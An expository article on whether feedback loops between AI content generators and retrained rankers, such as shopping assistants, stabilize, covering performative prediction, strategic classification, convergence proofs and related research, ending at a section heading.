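# Stability of Feedback Loops Between AI Content Generators and Ranking Systems

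## The feedback loop between content generators and rankers

A ranker is a model that scores or orders content. Search engines and recommender systems are rankers, and so is a language model that picks which sources to cite in its answer. Producers, the people or firms that publish the content, usually earn more from a higher rank, so they have a reason to write for the ranker. Many now use a generator, an AI system that writes or rewrites text so that a ranker will place it higher or cite it. The ranker's operator keeps retraining it on what people clicked, bought or read. What producers publish therefore ends up in the ranker's training data, and the retrained ranker changes what producers write next. Researchers study whether this loop stabilizes and, if so, on what kind of content.

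### One turn of the loop

In a hypothetical online shop, sellers use a language model to write their product pages. A shopper asks the shop's AI assistant for a good office lamp, the assistant ranks the available lamps, and the shopper buys one of the first few or leaves. Every few weeks, the shop retrains the assistant on the record of these visits.

All the parts of this example exist, though in different places. Axios' *Amazon pushes Alexa+ deeper into AI-powered shopping* (2026) reports that more than 300 million customers used Amazon's assistant Rufus in 2025, before Alexa for Shopping replaced it in May 2026. Amazon says independent sellers made more than 12 million listings with generative AI in 2025. Amazon Science's *The technology behind Amazon’s GenAI-powered shopping assistant, Rufus* describes retraining on customers' likes and dislikes of the answers, a different signal from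 purchases. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) does train on purchases, using real e-commerce logs. The assistant in *Modeling shopper interest broadness with entropy-driven dialogue policy* (2025) learns its ranking from clicks, including those made during live conversations.

One turn of the loop can start with the sellers, who see their own sales, their competitors' pages and, if the shop tells them, how often the assistant recommended their lamps. They do not see the assistant's parameters. They want sales, and the cheapest thing they can change is the text of their pages.

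*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested this step by itself, with an AI buyer choosing among eight products on a mock shop page. After 200 trial purchases, the researchers gave a second model the page, one product's features and every product's market share. That model rewrote the product's description, with instructions not to invent features, and the researchers ran the same 200 trials again. The product's share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points when Claude Sonnet 4 was the buyer, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1. The effect was very uneven. The change was not statistically significant in three quarters of the pairings of product category and buyer model, but a mousepad gained 21.8 points with GPT-4.1. Only one seller rewrote its description, and only once, so the experiment does not show what happens when competitors rewrite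 theirs in response.

The assistant ranks the pages using the shopper's request and the pages themselves, including their prices and ratings. The shopper mostly sees the pages ranked highest. The operator gets a log of which lamps the assistant recommended and which ones people bought. The log doesn't show how a lamp would have sold in another position or with another description. The operator adjusts the assistant's parameters until predicted purchases match the logged ones as closely as possible.

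When the model behind a shopping assistant is updated, sellers face a different assistant. Allouah and colleagues observed this when Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. Market shares moved substantially, and a bias towards the bottom row of the page became a bias towards the top row, although no seller had changed a listing.

*Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) models such a loop as a coupled dynamical system, in which each party's outputs are the other's inputs. Each party has an internal state x that changes with its inputs u and noise w according to x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), and it emits an output y(t) = g(x(t), u(t), w(t)). The state is, for example, the assistant's parameters or a seller's current beliefs about what will sell. Dean and colleagues found that research on recommender systems had mostly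 developed models of viewers separately from models of creators.

### Models that change their own data

The question of whether a prediction can be accurate when it influences the outcome is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a published economic forecast changes the economy and so makes itself wrong. Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied in 1954 that a published forecast can still come true if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) illustrates this argument with a square plot of the outcome against the forecast, both between 0 and 1. An unbroken curve from the left edge of the square to the right edge must touch the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal.

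Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, carried the idea over to models that learn from data. Write θ for the model's parameters and z = (x, y) for a data point. In the shop, x is a request together with a product page and y records whether the shopper bought. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how far the model's prediction on z misses. Ordinary machine learning takes a fixed distribution D of data points and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss:

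Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

Perdomo and colleagues replaced the fixed D with a distribution map, D(θ), the rule that gives the data which appear once the operator deploys the model with parameters θ. Everything that happens between deployment and the next log goes into this map, the sellers' rewriting as well as the shoppers' habit of buying what comes first. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

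PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

There are now two things one might want from a model. It is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model:

θ_PS minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ_PS)) over θ.

It is performatively optimal if no other model would do better after deployment, once that other model's own effect on the data counts too:

θ_PO minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)) over θ.

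The formulas look nearly alike, but the data are fixed as θ varies in the first and change with θ in the second. Repeated risk minimization means repeatedly retraining a model to best fit the data resulting from the previous model. Its fixed points are the stable models.

Perdomo and colleagues show the gap with a biased coin, an example that can be adapted to the shop. X is +1 for lamps whose page has a full specification and −1 for the others. The assistant predicts that a shopper buys with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + aθX, where μ is the shoppers' own taste for well-specified lamps and aθ is the added effect of the assistant's score. If μ = 0.2, a = 0.2 and θ starts at 0, retraining moves θ to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and it converges to μ/(1 − a) = 0.25. At that point, the assistant correctly predicts that 75% of shoppers will buy a well-specified lamp, and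 its average squared error is 0.1875.

The performative optimum lies elsewhere, at μ/(1 − 2a), or one third. That assistant predicts 83% where only 77% buy, and yet its average error is lower, at 0.1833, because the exaggerated score makes shoppers more predictable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. If φ is the model now in use, the performative risk of a new model θ splits into

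PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))].

The operator can lower the first term, the loss under present conditions, through learning, and can lower the bracketed term by steering people toward behavior the model predicts better. "Optimal" describes the operator's loss, and a shopper might well object to how the operator reduced it.

Stability and optimality do not imply each other, as Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Stability is far easier to check, because an operator can retrain and see whether a better model turns up. To certify an optimum, the operator would need to know what data every other possible model would bring about.

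How strongly the data react is the map's sensitivity, L. It is the smallest number for which

W₁(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ L‖θ − θ′‖

holds for every pair of models. W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least work it takes to shovel one distribution into the shape of another. L = 0 is ordinary machine learning, and Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles when L is small enough for the shape of the loss. Their map also has no memory: the same model brings about the same data whenever the operator deploys it. That is a strong assumption for a shop, since sellers who have learned a trick are unlikely to forget it when an old version of the assistant returns.

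### When people respond to the rule

In the coin example, the buyers changed the data. Strategic classification studies the case where the people being judged change it, by spending money or effort to alter their features and get a better decision. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) traces the field to Brückner and Scheffer (2011) and to *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. *Strategic Classification* opens with the example of school admission. The number of books in a household predicts a child's success at school, so a school might want to use it, but parents who hear of this can fill the attic with unread books.

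The model is a game with two players. Jury publishes a classifier f, which answers +1 (accept) or −1 (reject). Contestant has features x and may change them to any y at a cost c(x, y), and so moves to

Δ(x) = the y that maximizes f(y) − c(x, y).

Contestant gains 2 when its label changes from −1 to +1, so a rejected Contestant changes its features exactly when it can reach some accepted y at a cost below 2. Jury succeeds when its label for the altered features matches the true label for the original ones. Jury moves first and can plan for Contestant's response. If 30 books cost as much as admission is worth, and the school wants families that originally had more than 50, it should require 80. A family with 51 will buy the missing 29, but a family with 50 would gain nothing by buying 30. A family with 60 now has to buy 20 books just to be admitted. The cheaper the books, the higher the cut-off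 must be, and if books are free, no cut-off works.

Perdomo and colleagues noted that this is a special case of their framework, in which drawing people from the original population and replacing each x with Δ(x) gives D(θ). It fits the shop only in part, because no shop publishes its assistant's parameters. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* extends the theory to people who do not know the rule, and defines the "price of opacity" as the extra prediction error that comes from hiding it. Under a condition stated in the paper, this price is positive and the operator also does better by publishing the rule. The special case also differs from the shop in that Contestant plays against Jury alone, whereas a lamp can rise in a ranking only if another one falls.

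Filling the attic is an example of gaming, which is effort that raises a rank without making the content more useful. Hardt and colleagues use the word only for methods that are not dishonest. A broader definition also includes deception, which is content that leads readers to believe something the producer's own source material contradicts or does not support.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Work on retraining uses "stable" for the ranker: the operator retrains and gets the same model back. The sellers enter only through D(θ).

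Game theorists usually study the stability of the producers' choices. They hold the ranking rule fixed and look for a pure Nash equilibrium, in which each producer makes a definite choice of page and none can gain by changing alone. They also ask whether producers would reach such an equilibrium through better-response dynamics, in which one producer at a time makes any change that raises its own payoff.

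Under the strictest definition, the loop is stable only when the assistant is the best fit to the current log and no seller wants to change a page.

Either of the first two can hold without the other. If as many sellers switch from long pages to short ones each week as switch the other way, the log looks the same each time and retraining returns the same assistant, even though sellers keep switching. If instead all sellers have settled on the page style that the present assistant rewards, every page in the next log has that style, so style no longer distinguishes lamps that sell from lamps that do not. Retraining may then remove the weight on style, and the sellers start changing their pages again.

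None of the three means that the content is good. For example, every seller could advertise a flickering lamp as flicker-free. Shoppers would believe the claim and buy the lamp, the assistant would predict their purchases correctly, and the first seller to drop the claim would lose sales. The system would be at rest even though the flicker gave shoppers headaches. Retraining would not fix this unless returns or complaints entered the training data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data that a stable model brings about never provide evidence against it.

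### What AI changes

Hardt and colleagues use c for the cost of changing one's features, and a generator lowers it. One seller with over a thousand listings told Amazon that the company's AI tools had cut weeks of work to hours. A product page also has limited room, so once every page has the ideal format, the operator cannot set a higher standard for format.

Generators also let sellers react to rankings faster. Chain Drug Review describes an Amazon tool, Enhance My Listing, that uses real-time customer behaviour to suggest new titles and descriptions for existing listings. That behaviour depends partly on what Amazon's ranking showed customers, so the suggestions carry information about the ranking back to sellers without anyone having to study it.

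Some generators are openly designed to influence the ranker. Generative engine optimization (GEO) is the practice of rewriting content so that AI search systems rank or cite it more often. *E-GEO* (2025), a testbed for online shopping, includes a prompt for improving a product description, without changing the facts, "so that an LLM is more likely to rank it higher". In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model on pairs of better and worse rewriting strategies, judged by the visibility each achieved. They start from the premise that the best strategy changes as more producers optimize, a form of competition that the game of Jury and Contestant leaves out.

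The ranker is now often a language model, with biases that nobody designed. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) found that language models choosing between product descriptions consistently favoured those written by language models. This gives sellers a reason to use a generator even when they have nothing to hide and nothing to add. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, found that a generator promotes its document more effectively when it runs on the same language model as the ranker. Amazon lists Anthropic's Claude Sonnet among the models behind its assistant, and sellers can buy access to Claude too. They could test a page on a model closely related to the ranker before publishing it, though the custom parts of the assistant would limit how much they learn.

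Language models also cite documents, and a citation is a coarser reward than a rank. The two are fairly closely correlated. In *CHASE* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2026), a model ranked documents and then used them to write an answer with citations. A randomly picked cited document outranked a randomly picked uncited one about 85% of the time.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A proof holds for every shop that meets its assumptions, over any number of rounds, but it does not establish whether a particular shop meets them. For instance, an operator would have to estimate L from past deployments, which cover only a few of the possible models.

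Controlled experiments with language models can establish causes because researchers can change one factor and rerun everything else unchanged. Gao and colleagues had a model rewrite documents over 20 rounds to bring their features closer to those of the top-ranked ones. In all six domains, the correlation between closeness to those features and quality, as judged by a separate model, weakened, even though average quality hardly fell in several domains and rose in retail. They then repeated the rewriting in three domains with randomly chosen target features. In news, the correlation fell by 0.036, compared with 0.104 with the real targets, and in retail it did not fall at all. Most of the weakening therefore came from pursuing rank rather than from rewriting itself. Because the ranker stayed fixed throughout, the experiment tested only the producers' side of the loop and cannot show the long-run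 outcome when the ranker is retrained.

Only deployed platforms have real buyers and sellers with money at stake. But their data are the hardest to interpret, because prices, seasons and software updates all change along with the ranker. Operators usually keep their logs private, and even researchers who obtain them see only what people did under the old assistant. They can use the logs to test whether a new assistant would have predicted those purchases better, but they would have to deploy it to learn how sellers would rewrite their pages in response.

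## Proofs about retraining: when a ranker settles

How weakly the data must react for repeated risk minimization to settle depends on two properties of the loss. One is its curvature. A loss is γ-strongly convex if, as θ changes, it curves upward at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative γ:

ℓ(z; θ′) ≥ ℓ(z; θ) + ∇ℓ(z; θ)·(θ′ − θ) + (γ/2)‖θ′ − θ‖².

Here ∇ℓ is the gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss rises fastest as θ changes. The other property, β, limits how much that gradient can change when the data point changes:

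‖∇ℓ(z; θ) − ∇ℓ(z′; θ)‖ ≤ β‖z − z′‖.

Together with the sensitivity L, these numbers give the feedback ratio ρ = Lβ/γ. Write G(θ) for the model that the operator gets by retraining on the data from θ. Perdomo and colleagues showed that any two models satisfy

‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ ρ‖θ − θ′‖.

If ρ is below 1, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining approaches it at a linear rate. After t rounds, the distance to it is at most ρᵗ times the starting distance. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds of retraining cut the distance by a factor of at least a thousand. Guaranteeing the same reduction takes 66 rounds at ρ = 0.9 and 688 rounds at ρ = 0.99, or about 13 years of weekly retraining.

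### Why retraining contracts

Let θ and θ′ be two assistants. G(θ′) is the best fit to the data from θ′, so the average gradient at G(θ′) is zero on those data. The data distributions from θ and θ′ are at most L‖θ − θ′‖ apart in earth mover's distance, and moving a data point changes its gradient by at most β times the distance moved. The average gradient at G(θ′) on the data from θ therefore has norm at most Lβ‖θ − θ′‖.

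Strong convexity gives a limit from the other side. The gradient grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the best fit, and the best fit to the data from θ is G(θ). The same gradient is therefore at least γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖, so

γ‖G(θ) − G(θ′)‖ ≤ Lβ‖θ − θ′‖.

Dividing by γ gives the inequality above. This version assumes that the best fits lie inside the permitted range of parameters, while Perdomo and colleagues' proof also covers fits on the edge of that range. The rest follows from Banach's fixed-point theorem. If a map shrinks every distance by at least a fixed factor, it has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly converges to it from any start.

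Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this result an algorithmic counterpart to the theorem of Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon. The older argument needed only continuity, but it just proved that a self-consistent forecast exists. The contraction argument also gives a way to find one, and it works even if no available model can predict perfectly.

An operator can check the inequality against its own records. If ρ is below 1, each retraining changes the parameters by less than the previous one did. If the changes keep growing by more than sampling noise would explain, either ρ is at least 1 or something other than the assistant is changing the data. Shrinking changes are much weaker evidence about ρ, because they cover only the models the operator deployed.

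### The three quantities in a shop

Generators act most directly on L. In the credit-scoring simulation of Perdomo and colleagues, applicants want a low predicted risk of default, θ·x, and incur a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2c) for changing their features from x to x′. Their best response is to shift the changeable features by −cθ, so the sensitivity L equals c. Sellers want a high score, so they would shift theirs by +cθ. Under this penalty formula, a generator that cuts the penalty for every change to a tenth raises L, and with it ρ, tenfold.

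Generators can also lower γ. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, note that their proofs need only the average loss to be strongly convex under every data distribution that can arise. With squared error, the curvature in the weight of a page feature depends on how much that feature varies between pages. Once every seller's generator adds a full specification, that feature stops varying and γ falls towards zero.

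The operator can calculate β from the loss and the range of possible data, without deploying anything. β is large when a single extreme page can change the fit a lot, for example if the assistant counts keywords with no upper limit.

Without strong convexity, retraining may never settle, however weakly the data react to the model. Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a loss βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1 and y = Lθ. If θ starts at 0.01, y is slightly positive and the loss is lowest at θ = −1. That makes y negative, so the next fit is θ = 1, and retraining alternates between −1 and 1 forever. A smaller L doesn't help, because the loss has no curvature to keep the fit near the middle.

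### A one-number example

Suppose z measures how much better well-specified lamps sell than others, and θ is the assistant's estimate of that advantage. The loss is ½(z − θ)². After the operator deploys θ, the advantage averages 1 + sθ, where s is the strength of the feedback. The best fit is the average, so retraining gives

θ(t+1) = 1 + sθ(t).

For this loss, β = γ = 1 and L = |s|, so ρ = |s|. The stable model is 1/(1 − s), and each retraining multiplies the model's deviation from it by s.

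A positive s means that the assistant reinforces its own estimate, because it recommends well-specified lamps and shoppers buy what it recommends. A negative s means that the estimate undermines itself, which could happen if a high weight on specifications led sellers of bad lamps to generate specifications too, so that a full page no longer indicated a good lamp. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes the same effect in traffic, where a forecast of a fast trip attracts drivers who then slow the route down.

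The table shows the first four models after retraining starts at θ = 0. In the "halfway" column, the operator moves only half the distance to the new best fit.

| Feedback s | Stable model | Full retraining | Moving halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 | 0.5, 0.875, 1.156, 1.367 |
| −1.2 | 0.4545 | 1, −0.2, 1.24, −0.488 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.455, 0.4545 |
| 1.2 | −5 | 1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.368 | 0.5, 1.05, 1.655, 2.321 |

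At s = −1.2, full retraining overshoots by more each time. Moving halfway multiplies the error by −0.1 instead of −1.2, so the assistant settles almost at once. At s = 0.5, where full retraining already settles, the smaller steps only slow it down.

Smaller steps cannot stop the runaway growth at s = 1.2. If the operator moves a fraction η of the way, the error is multiplied by 1 − η(1 − s), which here is 1 + 0.2η and so is above 1 for every positive η. Moving part of the way is the same as taking a gradient step in this example, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved more generally that when ρ is 1 or more, gradient descent fails on some problems whatever step sizes the operator chooses. Smaller steps can still stop the swings at s = −1.2, where ρ is also 1.2, because ρ depends only on the size of the feedback and not on its direction.

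Real systems usually limit their parameters. If θ must lie between 0 and 10, it stops growing at 10, which is then a stable model because it is the best permitted fit to its own data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable model always exists when the permitted set is closed and bounded, the loss is convex and continuous, and L is finite. But a stable model can still be inaccurate, and here the assistant estimates the advantage at 10 when it averages 13.

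The operator could instead add a penalty on large parameters, which raises γ. With an added term of ¼θ², retraining at s = 1.2 gives (1 + 1.2θ)/1.5, so θ settles at 3.33, and its distance from that value shrinks by a fifth each round. Retraining is then stable, but the data average 5, so the assistant underestimates the advantage by a third.

A ρ above 1 does not show that a particular system will be unstable, either, because the inequality allows for the worst reaction compatible with L. In one of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' credit-scoring experiments, γ/β was about 0.01 and the sensitivity was 100, which puts ρ near 10,000, yet retraining still converged to the stable model. In the same simulator, Perdomo and colleagues saw retraining diverge once the sensitivity was high enough, but the theorem can't be used to predict the sensitivity at which that will happen.

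### Cut-offs

None of this applies if a tiny change in the model can cause a jump in the data. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, the model is a number θ between 0 and 1, fitted by squared error, and the outcome is 1 if θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining from θ = 0 gives 1, then 0, and keeps alternating. No model is stable, because the best fit to the resulting data is 1 when θ is below ½ and 0 otherwise. The sensitivity is infinite because ½ and a value just below it produce outcomes one unit apart, however small the gap between them.

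Moving halfway only narrows the cycle to between one third and two thirds. The performative optimum is θ = ½, with a squared error of ¼, but an operator who deployed it and retrained would immediately move away from it.

Jumps like this occur in real settings. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) describes schools that give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cut-off. In data from Wisconsin, students just below the cut-off graduated more often than those just above it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, also by Farina and Perdomo (2026), lists online search among the areas where researchers have observed such behaviour, and calls the usual restrictions on a model's influence "patently false in practice".

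Rankings have many cut-offs. If the assistant shows ten lamps, a tiny change in one weight can swap the tenth and eleventh, so shoppers see a different lamp. The effect is even larger when an assistant names only three products or cites four sources. Sellers can also change their behavior abruptly. If rewriting a page has a fixed cost, a seller does nothing until the expected gain exceeds that cost, and then changes the whole page.

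How much this matters depends on whether the jumps happen at the same θ. In a shop with millions of different requests, each swap happens at a slightly different θ, so the whole log may change smoothly. Sellers whose costs differ also rewrite at different θ, so their combined response may be smooth too. But if most sellers use the same generator, their costs and the advice they get are similar, and many of them could rewrite at nearly the same θ. The number of sellers is therefore a poor guide to how smoothly they react. That sellers who share a generator would rewrite together is a guess, which an operator would have to check against data on sellers' responses.

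### How far a stable model can be from the best one

Retraining leads at best to a stable model, and the operator might have preferred the performative optimum. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the two cannot be far apart if the loss is strongly convex and the data react weakly. Let Λ be the most the loss can change per unit of change in a data point. Then every stable model and every optimum satisfy

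‖θ_PO − θ_PS‖ ≤ 2ΛL/γ.

Let d be the distance between θ_PS and θ_PO. By strong convexity, the loss of θ_PO on the data from θ_PS is at least (γ/2)d² higher than the loss of θ_PS on the same data. Because θ_PO is the optimum, its loss on the data from θ_PO is no higher than the loss of θ_PS on the data from θ_PS. Switching from the data of θ_PO to those of θ_PS must therefore raise the loss of θ_PO by at least (γ/2)d². The switch moves the data by at most Ld, so it changes the loss by at most ΛLd. Hence (γ/2)d² ≤ ΛLd, which gives the bound d ≤ 2ΛL/γ. This argument doesn't need ρ to be below 1.

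In the coin example from the previous section, the stable model was 0.25 and the optimum was one third, a distance of 0.083. With γ = 2, L = 0.2, and Λ = 1 if predictions must remain probabilities, this distance is well below the bound of 0.2. Since β = 2, ρ = 0.2, which is why each retraining cut the remaining error to a fifth of its previous size.

In some loops, the stable model is also the optimum. This happens in the one-number example if the feedback moves the average of z but leaves its spread unchanged, because no model can then make the data more predictable. The same holds in Mendler-Dünner and colleagues' traffic example.

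In strategic classification, the optimum is the classifier Jury would publish after planning for Contestant's response. The bound therefore limits how much an operator loses by retraining after the response instead of planning for it. Finding the optimum directly is harder than retraining, because the performative risk can curve downward even when ρ is below 1. The later discussion of interventions covers methods that attempt it.

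### Fewer deployments and older logs

The theorem assumes that the operator sees the whole distribution D(θ) and finds the exact best fit. In practice, the operator has a finite log and updates the model with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each data point or small batch. The operator must also decide when to deploy the updated model, because only deployment changes the data.

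Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compared two deployment schedules. Under greedy deployment, the operator updates the model on a single data point, deploys it and collects the next point. Under lazy deployment, the operator makes many updates on data from the same deployed model before deploying again. The number of updates between deployments grows like kᵃ, where k counts deployments and a is a positive number the operator picks. Both schedules converge to the stable model if ρ is below 1.

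To reach an expected squared error of δ, greedy deployment needs on the order of 1/δ deployments and as many data points, while lazy deployment needs on the order of (1/δ)^(1/a) deployments and somewhat more than (1/δ)^(1+1/a) data points. Ignoring constants, for δ = 0.0001 and a = 2, greedy deployment needs about 10,000 deployments and 10,000 data points, while lazy deployment needs about 100 deployments and a million or more data points.

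The choice between greedy and lazy deployment also depends on feedback strength. Greedy deployment behaves like ordinary gradient descent with the curvature γ replaced by γ − Lβ, so its progress slows as ρ approaches 1. Lazy deployment comes close to full retraining between deployments, and that fitting doesn't depend on L. In simulations with a one-number model like the one above, greedy deployment did better under weak feedback and lazy deployment did better under strong feedback. Lazy deployment also did clearly better in the credit-scoring experiment with ρ near 10,000, where neither schedule had a guarantee.

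A large shop would probably choose the lazy schedule anyway. In their paper on minimal deployments, Farina and Perdomo give the example of a platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. At that pace, 66 rounds of retraining take years. The number of deployments their procedure needs doesn't grow as ρ approaches 1. Even at ρ = 1, it finds a single stable model when the set of parameters is convex and bounded. It first finds a stable mixture (explained in the next section), then averages the parameters of the models in it.

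Older logs can also help. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining on a combination of data from past deployments converges for a broader class of problems than retraining on the latest data alone, and that it can converge faster than is possible with the latest data. In the one-number example with s = −1.2, if the operator pools the two latest logs in equal parts, the models are 1, 0.4, 0.16, 0.664 and 0.506. They approach 0.4545 because the overshoot in one log partly cancels the overshoot in the other. At s = 1.2, the errors in both logs go in the same direction, so pooling only slows the divergence.

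Finite logs add noise that doesn't go away as the models converge. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) handles this noise by averaging only the later models, because the early ones still depend on the starting point. Wang, Wang and Johansson (2026), in *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation*, have the operator fit each model to the worst data distribution near the observed sample. Retraining this way also converges at a linear rate under similar conditions, but if the operator only approximates the worst case, the models converge only to a neighbourhood of the stable model.

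When an operator pilots a new assistant on some of its shoppers, the results may mislead because those shoppers react to it before the rest do. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar et al., 2026) proves limits on the resulting error. In its worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the model's predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the pilot looks better than the launch will be. The paper also finds that the more a model changes a population, the less it can reliably learn about that population.

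### When part of the data does not respond

Some of the log has nothing to do with the assistant. Some shoppers arrive already knowing which lamp they want, and some sellers never touch their pages. Lee and Zrnic model this by mixing two sources of data:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α)D(θ) + αP_t.

D(θ) responds to the assistant as before. P_t makes up a share α of the data and doesn't respond to the assistant, but it may change over time, for example with the seasons. Lee and Zrnic let α vary over time too. One round of retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by (1 − α)ρ instead of ρ, which makes convergence easier. A loop with ρ = 1.2 contracts if more than a sixth of the data doesn't respond to the assistant, and a loop with ρ = 3 contracts if more than two thirds doesn't.

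The price is that the stable model itself can move. Take the runaway case, s = 1.2, and let a quarter of the data come from an outside source with average p. Retraining then gives

θ(t+1) = 0.75(1 + 1.2θ(t)) + 0.25p = 0.75 + 0.25p + 0.9θ(t).

The errors shrink by a tenth each round. The stable model is 10 if p = 1 and 7.5 if p falls to 0. A one-unit change in a quarter of the data moves the target by 2.5 units, the maximum that Lee and Zrnic's bound on this drift allows. When an assistant is close to the edge of stability, seasonal changes in the data therefore cause larger changes in its target, and its errors shrink so slowly that it may never catch up.

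Lee and Zrnic's experiment shows both effects. They used credit data on 30,000 people, with a simulated group who adjust their features to the model and another who don't. They measured how much the loss exceeded that of each round's stable model, summed over rounds. A larger unresponsive share of the population reduced this extra loss when the unresponsive group stayed the same, but increased it when that group changed at random every round.

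For the shop, α is likely to fall as generators spread, because sellers who once left their pages unchanged can now have software revise them. A loop that used to settle could then stop settling, even if the assistant and the sellers who were already optimizing don't change.

### Neural rankers

The assistant is a neural network, so its loss violates the theorem's assumption of strong convexity. Swapping two hidden units along with all their connections changes the parameters but leaves every prediction the same. The loss therefore reaches its lowest value at more than one setting of the parameters, which is impossible for a strongly convex loss.

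Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, get around this by measuring everything in predictions instead of parameters. Sellers and shoppers respond to what the assistant recommends, and two sets of parameters that give the same recommendations should bring about the same data. Squared error is strongly convex in the prediction, whatever network produced it. Mofakhami and colleagues write f for the model's prediction function and require that

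χ²(D(f′), D(f)) ≤ K‖f′ − f‖²,

where K is the sensitivity in predictions. The χ² divergence takes the change in each data point's probability, squares it, divides by the point's original probability and adds up the results. They also assume that the gradient of the loss with respect to the prediction never exceeds some M, and that average differences between two models grow by at most a factor C when one measures them on the original data instead of the data after deployment. Retraining then contracts if

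√(CK)·M/γ < 1,

provided that the average of any two permitted prediction functions is also permitted. Networks of a fixed size generally fail this last condition. For them Mofakhami and colleagues prove a weaker result for squared error. The left side of the inequality doubles, and retraining reaches only a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, whose size depends on how closely the network can approximate the ideal fit.

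The χ² divergence is much stricter than the earth mover's distance, but replacing it with the earth mover's distance would break the guarantee that retraining settles. In one constructed case, retraining then alternates between two models forever, however small the sensitivity.

This strictness is a serious problem for generators. Suppose a phrase appears on 0.1% of pages under one assistant and on 20% under another that rewards it. Counting only whether the phrase is present, the data have moved by 0.199 in earth mover's distance. The χ² divergence is about 40, because it divides by the phrase's original frequency. Predictions between 0 and 1 can differ by at most 1, so K is at least about 40. With outcomes of 0 and 1 and squared error, M is at least ½, so the left side of the condition is at least 3. If the phrase is new, as generated text can be, the divergence is infinite.

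Mofakhami and colleagues give a model of behaviour that meets their conditions, called resample-if-rejected. Their motivating example is a platform that filters social media posts. The filter rejects a post with probability f(x) + δ, where f(x) is the post's score, and the author replaces a rejected post with a random draw from the original distribution. Both K and C equal 1/δ, so the guarantee for neural networks requires 2(1 − δ)/δ to be below 1, which means δ must be above two thirds. Since δ is also the lowest possible rejection rate, the guarantee covers only platforms that reject more than two thirds of even the best posts. On such platforms, the score has rather little effect on whether a post is rejected. The replacements are also random, whereas a generator tailors its content to what the ranker rewards.

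Their experiments applied this behaviour to a credit-scoring network with a single hidden layer of six units. Retraining converged at δ = 0.7 and δ = 0.9, as the theory predicted. They suggest that the stable network relies less on the features people can easily change, because retraining kept pairing the same outcome with random values of those features. A similar effect would be useful in a shop, where it would reduce the weight on page style, but it is less clear that it would happen there, because sellers don't choose their style at random.

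Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Nonlinear Performative Prediction* (2025) extends the analysis of retraining to nonlinear models, but its proof still relies on a strongly convex loss. Mofakhami and colleagues suggest measuring sensitivity in decisions, since people often see only what a system decides and not the prediction behind it. That would fit rankers better in that sellers respond to positions on the page, but worse in that positions change in jumps.

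Perdomo and colleagues' original theorem fits one common arrangement fairly well, in which an operator freezes most of the network and retrains only its last, linear layer, with a penalty on large weights. The loss is then strongly convex in the retrained parameters. But the data points are now the frozen network's internal descriptions of pages. To show that ρ is below 1, the operator would need to bound how far a seller's generator can move those descriptions by rewriting the text.

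## Proofs about strong feedback: hardness and randomization

When generators let sellers react quickly and cheaply, ρ can easily exceed 1, and the contraction theorem no longer applies. But the failure to converge might be due only to the retraining procedure. In the one-number example with s = −1.2, full retraining diverged, while moving halfway to the retrained model each round converged almost immediately. A better procedure might therefore find a stable model wherever one exists.

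In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that finding a single stable model, even approximately, is PPAD-complete when ρ is just above 1. No fast procedure is therefore likely to find one for every loop. The result holds even when the loss is squared error and the data shift by an affine function of the parameters (a linear function plus a constant).

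### What PPAD-complete means

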